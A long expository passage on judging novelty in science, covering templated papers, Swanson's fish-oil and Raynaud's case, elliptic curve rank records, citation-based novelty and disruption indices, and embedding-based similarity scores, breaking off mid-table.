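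None of these studies measured how many of the papers' authors used AI. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) treats increasingly formulaic titles as a sign of AI use, but people can also fill in templates without AI. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish organised mills from individuals working separately with LLMs. Records of how authors produced their manuscripts, or a comparison of one group's output before and after it adopted AI, would be better evidence.

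AI probably accelerated a rise in template-based papers that was already under way, but nobody can yet say by how much. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, attribute the rise to a combination of open data, machine-learning workflows, computing power and generative AI. If these factors depend on one another, AI may not have a separate effect to measure. An LLM can't draft a paper without results to write about, and before 2021, free NHANES data and software supported only a few such papers a year.

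## When is carrying an idea into a new field a real contribution?

A good deal of respected science consists of applying an old idea in a new field, so the surge in templated papers is not a reason to dismiss such work in general.

### The case for transfer

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman modelled growth as a process in which people combine old ideas into new ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (Wu, 2025) traces the view of novelty as recombination to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Some citation-based measures build on this view by identifying unusual combinations among a paper's references.

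Scientists cope with a growing literature by dividing into specialties small enough to follow. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, point out that the possible connections between specialties then grow much faster than the literature, and that most go unnoticed. Someone who carries a finding from one specialty to another may therefore be making a connection that no insider was about to make.

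The philosopher Mary Hesse explained in the 1960s how an analogy can generate hypotheses. Physicists compared the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. Both move and collide, which Hesse called the positive analogy. Billiard balls have colours and molecules do not, which is part of the negative analogy. New predictions come from the neutral analogy, the properties of billiard balls that molecules might or might not share.

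In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that a good analogy carries over the relations between things rather than their surface features. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they infer that electrons circle the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow and hot. Replacing vitamin D with cadmium in an NHANES paper is possible because both are columns in the same dataset, so by Gentner's standard it is barely an analogy.

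Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, called most research "normal science", in which researchers extend an accepted way of solving problems to new problems. In one of his examples, Galileo studied balls rolling down one slope and up another, Christiaan Huygens treated a pendulum as a similar problem, and Daniel Bernoulli then did the same for water flowing out of a hole in a tank. Kuhn thought that normal scientists often know roughly what answer to expect, and that the hard part is reaching it. Bernoulli, for example, had to work out how a jet of water resembles a pendulum.

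### The case against mechanical transfer

Applying a research template to a new field can produce a new finding even when nobody has to work anything out. For example, a regression template does not determine whether cadmium is associated with hearing loss, since that depends on the data. Critics of mechanical transfer say that such work adds nothing the template did not already imply, which is too strong if taken literally. But the template does fix the method, its assumptions, its weaknesses and the kind of conclusion researchers can draw, so readers learn very little if the result is also easy to guess.

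Weitzman's model supports both sides of this question. He concluded that there are so many possible combinations of ideas that growth is limited by people's capacity to turn promising ones into something usable. On that view, merely producing another combination adds to an already plentiful supply, and the valuable work is choosing combinations and testing them.

### Swanson's method of joining two literatures

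Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, devised a procedure for finding combinations. Suppose one set of papers shows that A changes B, and another shows that B affects a disease, C. Anyone who reads both could suspect that A affects C. If the two sets never cite each other and no other paper cites them together, the connection may have gone unnoticed.

Swanson's first example, from 1986, was about Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood flow to the fingers and toes. According to *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later tool for the same kind of search, Swanson found a few reports that patients with Raynaud's had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched the literature on these blood factors for papers whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Those papers showed that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.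 Fish oil was A, the changes in the blood were B, and Raynaud's was C.

Either link in such a chain can be wrong. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing any symptoms. Swanson and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser meant the method to draw attention to connections worth investigating, not to prove them.

Doctors investigated this idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), a trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers cooled the patients' hands and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not in those with secondary Raynaud's, which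 accompanies another disease.

*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) presented an early report of the trial as support for the method. The trial does support it, but only modestly. Of 11 patients with primary Raynaud's who took fish oil and had an attack in the first test, five could not be made to have one at a later visit, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. The trial report gives a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, which is the usual threshold, but Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for such small groups, gives about 0.16 for the same counts.

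It is also unclear how much Swanson influenced the trial. The trial's report explains the choice of fish oil by the favourable response of blood vessels when blood runs short, so other researchers may have reached the idea more directly. Swanson and Smalheiser concede that nobody can know whether someone had already thought of a connection, and claim only that nobody had published it.

### What made the fish-oil idea valuable?

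The A–B–C template did not single out fish oil. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked Raynaud's indirect connections by the number of links they shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson later connected with migraine, came 166th on the migraine list. A more elaborate score ranked both even lower. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and a classifier trained to discard unhelpful links. Fish oil's rank improved from 141st to 45th under the most favourable settings.

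Much of the value therefore came from Swanson's choice of a candidate with a specific physiological mechanism and a treatment that doctors could test within weeks. ARROWSMITH, the software he built with Smalheiser, took the titles of papers on A and on C from MEDLINE, a database then holding 8 million records, and listed the words that both sets shared, apart from about 5,000 on an exclusion list. It left the user to choose which shared words might point to a real argument, and Swanson and Smalheiser say that this takes a high level of subject expertise.

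By 1996 they had used the template seven times.

| Year | A and C | What came of it by 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Fish oil and Raynaud's disease | A small trial found a benefit |
| 1988 | Magnesium deficiency and migraine | More than 12 research groups reported low magnesium in migraine or benefit from supplements |
| 1990 | Arginine and somatomedin C, a growth-related hormone | Medical researchers proposed a trial |
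| 1994 | Dietary magnesium and neurological disease | A suggestion for research |
| 1995 | Indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, and Alzheimer's disease | A warning that the drug might worsen patients' cognition |
| 1995 | Oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease | Possible explanations for a known association |
| 1996 | Phospholipases, a group of enzymes, and sleep | A list of proposed experiments |

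Swanson and Smalheiser write that medical researchers corroborated the hypotheses in "several cases", but they describe supporting results only for fish oil and for magnesium in migraine. In the later examples, they had to use the template differently because researchers had already connected both indomethacin and oestrogen with Alzheimer's disease. For indomethacin, they looked for links that the existing papers had missed and found that the drug, which appeared to protect people, might also harm them.

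These seven cases cannot show how often the template works, because the two researchers selected them. To find out, someone would also have to test candidates drawn at random from the ranked lists.

### Four questions to ask about a port

Four questions help separate a real contribution from a mechanical one. Could the transfer have failed? Did the idea need adapting? Did researchers learn something about the method or the field? Would an expert have predicted the result?

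Information theory puts a number on the possibility of failure. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so unlikely outcomes carry more. If a port succeeds with probability p, one more trial yields on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If an attempt to carry an idea into a new field is equally likely to succeed or fail, its outcome provides 1 bit of information. If attempts of a certain kind succeed 95% of the time, a success provides 0.07 bits and a failure 4.32 bits, for an average of 0.29 bits. A researcher would need three or four such attempts to learn as much as from one at even odds. An author who publishes only the successes also leaves out the failures, each of which provides almost 60 times as much information as a success.

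The first attempts to carry a method into new fields are usually worth more than later ones, because nobody yet knows how often the method will work. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance that the next attempt will succeed. It gives 50% before any attempts and 19/20, or 95%, after 18 successes and no failures. The expected information from the result is therefore 1 bit for the first attempt and 0.29 bits for the nineteenth, although the two papers may look equally good.

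A high chance of failure is not enough to make carrying an idea into a new field worthwhile. Only about 0.3% of the accounting signals that Novy-Marx and Velikov mined passed their tests. Nearly all of them failed because the search was blind, not because the researchers were testing a bold hypothesis.

Some of the measured information is also noise. In the previous section's grid of 5,000 exposure–outcome pairs, 5% of the associations are real, and each is tested with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05. Each test result carries 0.43 bits on average, but only 0.12 of these bits concern whether the association is real. The rest comes from random error in the tests.

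When a method has to be adapted to a new setting, that is a sign that the setting differs from the old one in a way that matters. For example, Mendelian randomization assumes that the genetic variants affect the disease only through the exposure. This may hold for cholesterol but fail for another exposure, and an author who finds a way around the failure has contributed something the template lacked. A study can also contribute without adapting its method, as the fish-oil trial did when it tested a new claim with an ordinary placebo-controlled design. And an adaptation can take hard work without producing a useful result.

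Carrying an idea into a new field can teach us something whether or not the idea works there. The fish-oil trial suggested that primary and secondary Raynaud's respond differently, which was not what Swanson had combined two literatures to show. A failure can show where a method stops working, which is one reason to try alignment methods found by AI agents on new models and tasks. The eight papers that forecast the share of male and female authors in narrow medical fields taught much less. The researchers could have written much the same papers whatever the counts were, and they learned nothing about whether their forecasts were reliable.

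Expert predictions can show whether a finding was foreseeable, which a success rate cannot. Most exposure–outcome pairs may show no association, yet a toxicologist could probably name many of those that do. Experts need to record their predictions before they see the results, since almost any connection can seem obvious afterwards. The fish-oil case is hard to judge because nobody asked specialists in 1985 what they expected.

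None of these questions measures importance. Suppose doctors are 95% sure that a drug for adults will also work in adolescents. A trial that confirms this yields little information by the formula, but it may settle which treatment thousands of patients receive. A coin toss yields a full bit but teaches nothing useful. Surprising results are also more likely to be false, just as the share of false findings in the 5,000-pair grid rises when fewer of the pairs are real.

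### Elliptic curves

A recent case in mathematics shows how much an old method can still produce. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians look for its rational points, the solutions in which x and y are both fractions. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the others. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether the rank has an upper limit.

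In 2006 Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 by slicing a particular surface in the right way. The record stood for 18 years, until Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29 in 2024. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, then used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #273* dates from 20 August 2026 and its *curve #302* from three days later. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that the prompt was relatively simple, though Alpöge and Howell both knew the field well.

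theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on the social network Mathstodon that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had found a curve of rank at least 32 by 17 October. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that searchers have since found two more, and that all the new curves were found with Elkies's 2006 technique. Li, an amateur number theorist who works in microchip engineering, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves.

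The search could have failed, but how much we learn from it depends on whether a trial means testing one curve or running the whole search. Any single curve will almost certainly not break the record, so testing one gives almost no information. It was much less certain whether the whole search would find a record-breaking curve, so its result gives more.

For years, Elkies's surface was the only one known to be useful for finding high-rank curves. Li began to find others in August, after adapting a part of the template that earlier searchers had kept fixed.

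The records showed that the technique could go beyond rank 29. They also raised the lowest possible value for an upper limit on rank, but did not settle whether such a limit exists. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, told Quanta Magazine that answering that question would seem to require "some kind of genuine new idea".

After the curves of rank 30 and 31 appeared, Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes half-expected new records every week, which would have suggested that someone had a secret method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks. The weekly records never came, so he concluded that nobody had one.

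The curves have one clear advantage over templated health papers because false positives are easy to rule out. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 points for the record curve, and a computer can check that they satisfy the equation and are independent. A mass search can therefore produce thousands of curves without filling the literature with errors. An association in survey data has no comparable check, and testing it again usually requires new participants.

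### Replication

Replication deliberately reuses a template to ask the same question again. It needs little adaptation, and an expert may well predict the outcome, so it does badly on two of the four questions. It is still valuable because keeping the method and question the same makes a different result easier to interpret.

If 5% of the associations in the 5,000-pair grid are real, only 46% of the significant results are real. A second team that tests one of these results on new participants, with the same power and threshold, gains an average of 0.48 bits of information about whether the association is real, four times as much as from the first test of a new pair. If the replication succeeds, the probability that the association is real rises from 46% to 93%. A further replication then yields only about 0.12 bits, no more than testing a new pair.

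These figures assume that chance is the only source of error and that the two teams' errors are independent. A second team that reanalyses the same participants adds far less evidence, because any chance pattern that misled the first team is still in the data.

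## What do citation-based novelty measures capture?

Asking experts to predict results can work for a few papers, but not for the thousands that now appear each year. Many researchers have tried to measure novelty from citations instead, because databases already record them. Some measures are based on unusual combinations in a paper's reference list, and others on how later papers cite it.

### Unusual pairs of journals

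Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced a widely used measure in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). They treat each journal as a stand-in for a body of knowledge, so a paper that cites two journals is combining two bodies of knowledge. The calculation has four steps:

1. List every pair of journals in the paper's references.
2. Count how often each pair appears together in reference lists across the whole database.
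3. Shuffle the citations at random many times, keeping the number of references and citations that each paper has, and count the pairs again in each shuffled network.
4. Subtract the average shuffled count from the real count and divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. The result is the pair's z-score.

A positive z-score means that papers cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict, and a negative one means less often. Uzzi and colleagues measure a paper's conventionality by the median of its z-scores and its novelty by the 10th percentile, where a low score means high novelty.

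Suppose a paper on diet and heart disease cites one article from each of four journals, in nutrition, epidemiology, cardiology and machine learning. Four journals make six pairs (the counts are invented):

| Pair | Real count | Average shuffled count | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition and epidemiology | 900 | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Epidemiology and cardiology | 700 | 400 | 20 | 15 |
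| Nutrition and cardiology | 460 | 300 | 16 | 10 |
| Epidemiology and machine learning | 36 | 60 | 8 | −3 |
| Nutrition and machine learning | 10 | 40 | 6 | −5 |
| Cardiology and machine learning | 8 | 50 | 7 | −6 |

The median is halfway between −3 and 10, or 3.5. With so few pairs, the 10th percentile is the lowest score, −6. The paper therefore counts as fairly conventional overall, with a few unusual pairs. Uzzi and colleagues found that papers with a highly conventional core and a few very unusual pairs were the most likely to be heavily cited.

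Shuffling millions of citations takes a lot of computing. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, describe a simpler version by Lee, Walsh and Wang, which replaces the shuffling with a formula:

commonness = (N_ij × N) / (N_i × N_j)

Here N is the number of pairs in all reference lists that year, N_i and N_j are the numbers that include each journal, and N_ij is the number that include both. If the nutrition journal is in 10,000 of a million pairs and the machine-learning journal is in 20,000, 200 pairs would be expected to include both by chance. If 20 do, the commonness is 0.1. The paper's score is the negative natural logarithm of its 10th-percentile commonness, so a 10th-percentile commonness of 0.1 gives a score of 2.3. In this version a high score means high novelty, the reverse of the original.

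### Pairs that nobody has made before

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) count only pairs of journals that no earlier paper has cited together. They give more credit for pairs that were harder to make. For each journal, they record how often authors cite it alongside every other journal, then compare the two records by cosine similarity. Two journals with many neighbours in common are easy to combine. The paper's score adds up the new pairs:

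W = Σ (1 − cosine similarity)

A paper with two new pairs, one with a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.2, scores 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. In Bornmann and colleagues' version, a new pair counts only if another paper repeats it within three years. This removes some accidental pairs but makes it impossible to score a new paper.

### Do experts agree with the scores?

Bornmann and colleagues compared both measures with expert opinion on 23,206 biomedical papers from 2013 to 2015. The experts had recommended the papers on the website F1000Prime and attached tags such as "new finding" or "confirmation". If a measure captures novelty, papers with higher scores should have more novelty-related tags and fewer "confirmation" tags. The table shows the change in the expected number of tags when the score rises by one standard deviation.

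| Tag | Lee and colleagues' version | Wang and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| New finding | +7.5% | −3.9% |
| Hypothesis | +17.7% | +1.6% |
| Novel drug target | +58.8% | −4.1% |
| Technical advance | +28.8% | −0.1% (not significant) |
| Confirmation | −13.5% | −0.7% (not significant) |

Scores from the version by Lee and colleagues moved in the right direction for every tag, and Bornmann and colleagues recommend it. Bornmann and colleagues question using the Wang measure (W), but the way they calculated it may partly explain its poor result. The formula cannot produce a W below zero, yet their sample includes scores as low as −152.86.

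Even the better measure is of little use for judging a single paper. Its best result was for drug targets, where the score and the publication year together gave a pseudo-R² of 2.8% (100% would be a perfect fit). An expert could also give the "technical advance" tag to a port, because the tag covers the "novel use of an existing technique". Agreement with that tag therefore doesn't show that a measure can tell a port from a new method.

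Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, tested Uzzi's original z-score on papers from *PLOS ONE*. They took 874 papers with novelty tags from the same website, now called H1 Connect, and matched each with an untagged paper from the same issue and discipline with the same number of authors.

A low z-score means high novelty, so if the measure works, tagged papers should have lower scores. Papers tagged for a new drug target or an interesting hypothesis had lower scores, though the result for hypotheses was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The difference for technical advances was not statistically significant. But papers tagged as new findings had higher scores, also significant only at the 10% level, and the tagged papers as a whole did not differ significantly from the others.

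Even these mixed results look more certain than they are. Zhao and colleagues repeated the matching five times and pooled the results, so the 84 drug-target papers appear in the regression as 420. If the matched papers were different each time, the true standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large as the reported ones. The drug-target result would then not be significant at the 5% level.

Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that uses MeSH terms, the subject headings the US National Library of Medicine assigns to biomedical papers, instead of journals. It scores a paper by the share of its pairs of terms that are unusually far apart, judged by how often the terms appear together, what they mean and where they sit in the library's classification. This measure agreed better with the experts, but the differences in score were small. Papers tagged for an interesting hypothesis averaged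 0.157, compared with 0.135 for their matches, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.1.

One of their own examples of high novelty is puzzling. A paper on measuring variation in images has only four MeSH terms, and four of the six possible pairs count as novel. One of these is "Humans" and "Image Processing, Computer-Assisted". The two terms belong to distant branches of the classification, but using computers to process images of people is not a new idea.

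Citation-based novelty measures may mostly capture the distance between subjects. Zhao and colleagues cite Fontana and colleagues' *New and atypical combinations* (2020) for the criticism that reference-based measures may reflect how interdisciplinary a paper is, not how novel it is. References are also an imperfect record of where ideas come from. Bornmann and colleagues cite interviews in which researchers traced the ideas in their landmark papers to practical problems and conversations with colleagues, and not necessarily to earlier publications.

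### The disruption index

The disruption index, or CD index, ignores which journals a paper cites and looks at what later papers cite. It divides the later papers into three groups:

- n_i cite the paper but none of its references.
- n_j cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

CD = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

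If the three groups contain 40, 10 and 50 papers, the index is (40 − 10) / 100 = 0.3. The index reaches its maximum of 1 when every later paper cites the new work but none of its references, and its minimum of −1 when every later paper cites both. Researchers call high-scoring papers disruptive and low-scoring ones consolidating.

Researchers cannot calculate the index on the day a paper is published, because no later papers exist yet. They usually count citations over the next five years, but even that can be too short, as it would have been for Mendel's work on heredity, which went unrecognized for decades. Wu therefore classes the index as a measure of impact, not of novelty.

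A high score also has more than one possible explanation. Later authors may cite a paper but not its references because the paper made that earlier work obsolete, or because they have never heard of it. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes an argument by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations and poor communication between subfields.

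Despite such doubts, the index has entered policy debates. An article in *Science* used it to argue that academics become less disruptive with age, and linked this decline to the absence of mandatory retirement. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) is a response to that article.

### Has science become less disruptive?

A 2023 *Nature* study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made the index famous. It covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, according to The Economist. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) summarizes the result as a drop in the average score of around 90%, to nearly zero, between 1945 and 2010.

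Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so n_j and n_k are both zero. A single citation then gives the paper a score of 1.

Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with this maximum score among the 22.5 million from Web of Science, the study's main source of papers. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of a published chart, but the averages still included them. In SciSciNet, an open database, 97% of the papers with the maximum score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

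Such records became rarer over time, which would lower the average score even if research had not changed. When Holst and colleagues removed all papers and patents with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

A small share of bad records is enough to cause this. If 4.3% of papers score 1, as in Web of Science, they add 0.043 to the average, which is more than the 0.040 that Park and colleagues give as the score of an average paper.

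Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that much of the problem lies in the critics' own database. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the references for 45. The original study had already excluded the other three. Of the critics' records that Park and colleagues could match to another database, 20% were not research. The critics' sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides and books from the *Captain Underpants* series.

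Park and colleagues removed every paper without references from the critics' data and still found a decline of 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model to their own original data, the score for papers fell by 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

This is good evidence that some decline remains, but not that it is as steep as the original 90%. The index is also fragile. Nobel-winning papers average 0.131, while an obscure paper whose reference list is missing needs only one citation to score 1.

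Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raise a different problem. As authors publish more papers with longer reference lists, older papers collect more citations. Take the paper with groups of 40, 10 and 50. If ten of the 40 papers that cited only it had also cited one of its references, and 100 more papers had cited those references without citing it, the groups would be 30, 20 and 150. The score would fall from 0.3 to 0.05, although the paper itself is unchanged. According to The Economist, Petersen and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

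*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critique now has a milder title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still says that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, though it does not claim that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says the decline is large and that more than 100 independent studies have found it. If many of those studies use the same index or databases, they may share errors, but Park and colleagues also cite some studies that use no citation data.

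The two sides still disagree about the data. Web of Science is not openly available, so Holst and colleagues had to reconstruct the original sample, and Funk says they did so improperly. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved, but he pointed to a possible compromise. He also quotes Funk's view that citation measures are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure", namely ideas.

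### How a port can look new

These scores seem to have a weakness that matters for template-multiplied research, though this is inferred from their formulas and not from a test on ported papers.

Authors who port a method from another field usually cite journals from both fields. If authors in the two fields rarely cite each other, the paper contains unusual journal pairs even if the port took little work. The paper on diet and heart disease may be an example if its authors ran a standard machine-learning program on survey data and cited one article about the program. Without that citation, only the three medical pairs would remain, and the paper's lowest z-score would rise from −6 to 10, making it conventional instead of novel.

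A pair of journals can also be unusual without being new. In the example, the epidemiology and machine-learning journals appeared together 36 times and still had a z-score of −3. Dozens of authors could apply the same program to epidemiology, and each paper would get some credit for an unusual combination until the pair became common.

The Wang measure handles repeats better, because a pair of journals counts as new only once. However, someone who carries the same template into ten fields may produce new pairs in each. Requiring another paper to repeat the pair within three years could even help the first paper in a templated series, since its imitators would repeat the pair.

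A port's disruption index would depend on how well known the original method is. Suppose 40 later papers cite the port but not the original method, and 10 cite both. If only 50 other papers cite the port's references, the port scores 0.3 and looks fairly disruptive, perhaps because readers in the new field think it introduced the method. If the method is famous and 10,000 other papers cite it, the same port scores 0.003.

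Templates that stay within one field should get low novelty scores from the journal-pair measures. A paper that replaces vitamin D with cadmium in an NHANES regression will probably cite much the same nutrition and epidemiology journals as the vitamin D paper did. But an epidemiologist with a new idea may cite those journals too, and would get the same low score. The measures would also miss a new connection of the kind Swanson's method makes, between two groups of papers that never cite each other, if both groups appear in the same journals.

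## Can text similarity reveal a repeated idea?

A journal is a crude proxy for an idea because it may publish articles on hundreds of subjects. *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding* proposes comparing the content of a paper's references instead of the journals they appeared in. Other measures instead compare the paper's own text with that of earlier papers. Hain and colleagues did this for patents, counting a patent as novel if its text was very different from that of every other patent.

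To compute a measure of this second kind, researchers choose which text to use, turn it into an embedding, find the nearest earlier papers, and convert the distances into a score.

### From text to embedding

How well text similarity finds relevant earlier papers depends heavily on which text is compared. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the share of relevant earlier papers that appeared among the 30 nearest neighbours of each of 500 submissions to a machine-learning conference. With the SPECTER2 embedding model, the share was 16% using titles alone, 26% using abstracts and 28% using both, so even the best option missed almost three-quarters of the relevant papers.

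Comparing only titles and abstracts can also miss what is new in a paper. In *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, Safari and Babaei (2026) analyzed the titles and abstracts of 13,847 articles and acknowledge that these cannot directly capture a new method, original data or anything that appears only in the full text.

SPECTER2 turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Like its predecessor, *SPECTER* (2020), it learned from citations. Each training example has three papers: a query paper Q, a paper P⁺ that it cites and a paper P⁻ that it does not. *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) gives the quantity that training tries to reduce:

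loss = max(d(Q, P⁺) − d(Q, P⁻) + m, 0)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a fixed margin. If m is 1 and the cited paper is at distance 4 and the uncited one at 4.5, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the uncited paper is at least 1 further away than the cited one. SPECTER2 learned from six million such examples in 23 fields. Since researchers mostly cite work in their own field, this training probably moves papers from the same field closer together.

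In *SciRepEval*, Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues (2022) designed SPECTER2 to give each paper several embeddings, but each embedding is suited to a type of task, such as classification or search, rather than to a part of the paper's idea, such as its method.

### From neighbours to a score

Let d(P, Q) now be the cosine distance between papers P and Q, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Let N₁, N₂ and so on be the papers in the reference pool C closest to P, nearest first.

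The simplest score is the minimum distance, which Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding*:

s_min(P, C) = d(P, N₁)

This score depends on a single paper, which may not be the one that matters. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. The median rank of that work among the paper's neighbours was eighth. A score that averages over k neighbours has a better chance of including it:

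s_k(P, C) = [d(P, N₁) + … + d(P, N_k)] / k

Suppose the three nearest papers are at distances of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09. The minimum distance is 0.04 and the mean distance for k = 3 is 0.06.

Whether 0.06 is a lot depends on how crowded that part of the literature is. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, therefore compare a paper's mean distance with those of its neighbours. Their relative neighbour density is the percentage of the n nearest papers that are at least as crowded as P:

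s_rel(P, C) = 100 × (number of N_j with s_k(N_j, C) ≤ s_k(P, C)) / n

They use n = 100 and k = 50. In the small example, suppose the three neighbours have mean distances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08 to their own nearest papers. Two of the three values are below 0.06, so the score is 67.

The local outlier factor (LOF), a general method for finding unusual data points, makes a similar comparison as a ratio. It first replaces each distance with a "reachability" distance, which stops a few very close papers from producing an enormous density:

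r(P, N) = max(d(P, N), distance from N to its own k-th neighbour)

density(P) = 1 / (average of r(P, N) over P's k neighbours)

LOF(P) = (average density of P's k neighbours) / density(P)

A factor near 1 means P is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a higher factor means P is more isolated than they are. Without the reachability adjustment, the small example gives a factor of about 1.9.

### Scores that change when the paper does not

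Calling an idea repeated requires a similarity threshold, and the right threshold depends on the model. Liu and colleagues used SPECTER2 to score the similarity of research problems from related and unrelated papers. Related pairs averaged 0.94 and unrelated pairs 0.84, so even the average unrelated pair would pass a threshold of 0.8. After the team retrained the model, the averages were 0.79 and 0.06, and the average related pair would fall just short of the same threshold.

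A similarity threshold is also more likely to produce a false match as the pool of papers grows. If each unrelated paper independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold, a pool of 1,000 papers has about a 10% chance of producing at least one false match, and a pool of 30,000 has about a 95% chance.

The distances also shrink as the pool grows, because adding papers can only reduce the distance to the nearest one or leave it unchanged. In a simple model where papers spread evenly over D dimensions, doubling the pool multiplies the typical nearest cosine distance by 2^(−2/D). With D = 10, that is a fall of 13%. Safari and Babaei found a mean distance of 0.060 to the ten nearest papers from the previous two years, with a standard deviation of 0.015. A 13% fall in that mean would be about half a standard deviation, even if authors were as inventive as before.

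Safari and Babaei deal with this by scoring each paper relative to others from the same year. They can therefore tell whether groups of authors moved relative to one another, but not whether novelty rose or fell overall. After 2022, papers whose first authors worked in countries where English is not dominant fell by about 7 percentile points relative to the rest. These papers had scored higher before, so the gap narrowed. The data do not show who used an LLM, and a change in wording could produce the same result as a change in ideas.

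Wu uses the shrinking distances to identify fast-growing areas. If a paper's k-th nearest neighbour would have been much further away three years earlier, the paper is joining such an area. In economics, these papers tended to collect more citations, while isolated papers were more likely to score as disruptive.

Differences between fields cause a further problem. Wang and colleagues tested their measure on papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and *Nature Medicine*. They labelled recent papers novel and older, highly cited papers not novel. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one. Random scoring would give 0.5.

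| Measure | NeurIPS | *Nature Medicine* | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to the five nearest papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Relative neighbour density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |

The raw distance performed well on machine-learning papers alone but worse than chance on the mixed set, because some non-novel machine-learning papers were further from their neighbours than novel medical papers were from theirs.

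The labels limit what this test can show, because one of the "non-novel" papers was *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models. It has close neighbours now because so many people built on it. A measure can therefore do well on this test by detecting that an area is crowded today, even if it can't detect whether a paper repeated an earlier idea when it appeared.

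The formulas for relative measures also imply that they can miss template-multiplied research. Suppose 500 NHANES papers with the same design crowd into one region. Each has very close neighbours, but so do its neighbours, so a typical paper would have a LOF near 1 and a relative density near 50, much like an ordinary paper in a quiet field. Raw distance would at least show the crowding.

### Why a port escapes

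A small model shows why text similarity can miss a method that someone has carried into a new field. Suppose a paper's embedding is the sum of a field part and a method part:

v = √w · f + √(1 − w) · m

Here f and m are arrows of length 1 that represent the field and the method, and w is the weight of the field. Suppose also that every field and every method has its own direction, all at right angles to one another. Then v has length 1 too, and the cosine similarity of two papers is:

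similarity = w (f₁ · f₂) + (1 − w) (m₁ · m₂)

Each product in brackets is 1 if the two papers share the field or method and 0 if they do not. With w = 0.7:

| Pair of papers | Similarity | Similarity without the field part |
|---|---|---|
| Same field, same method | 1 | 1 |
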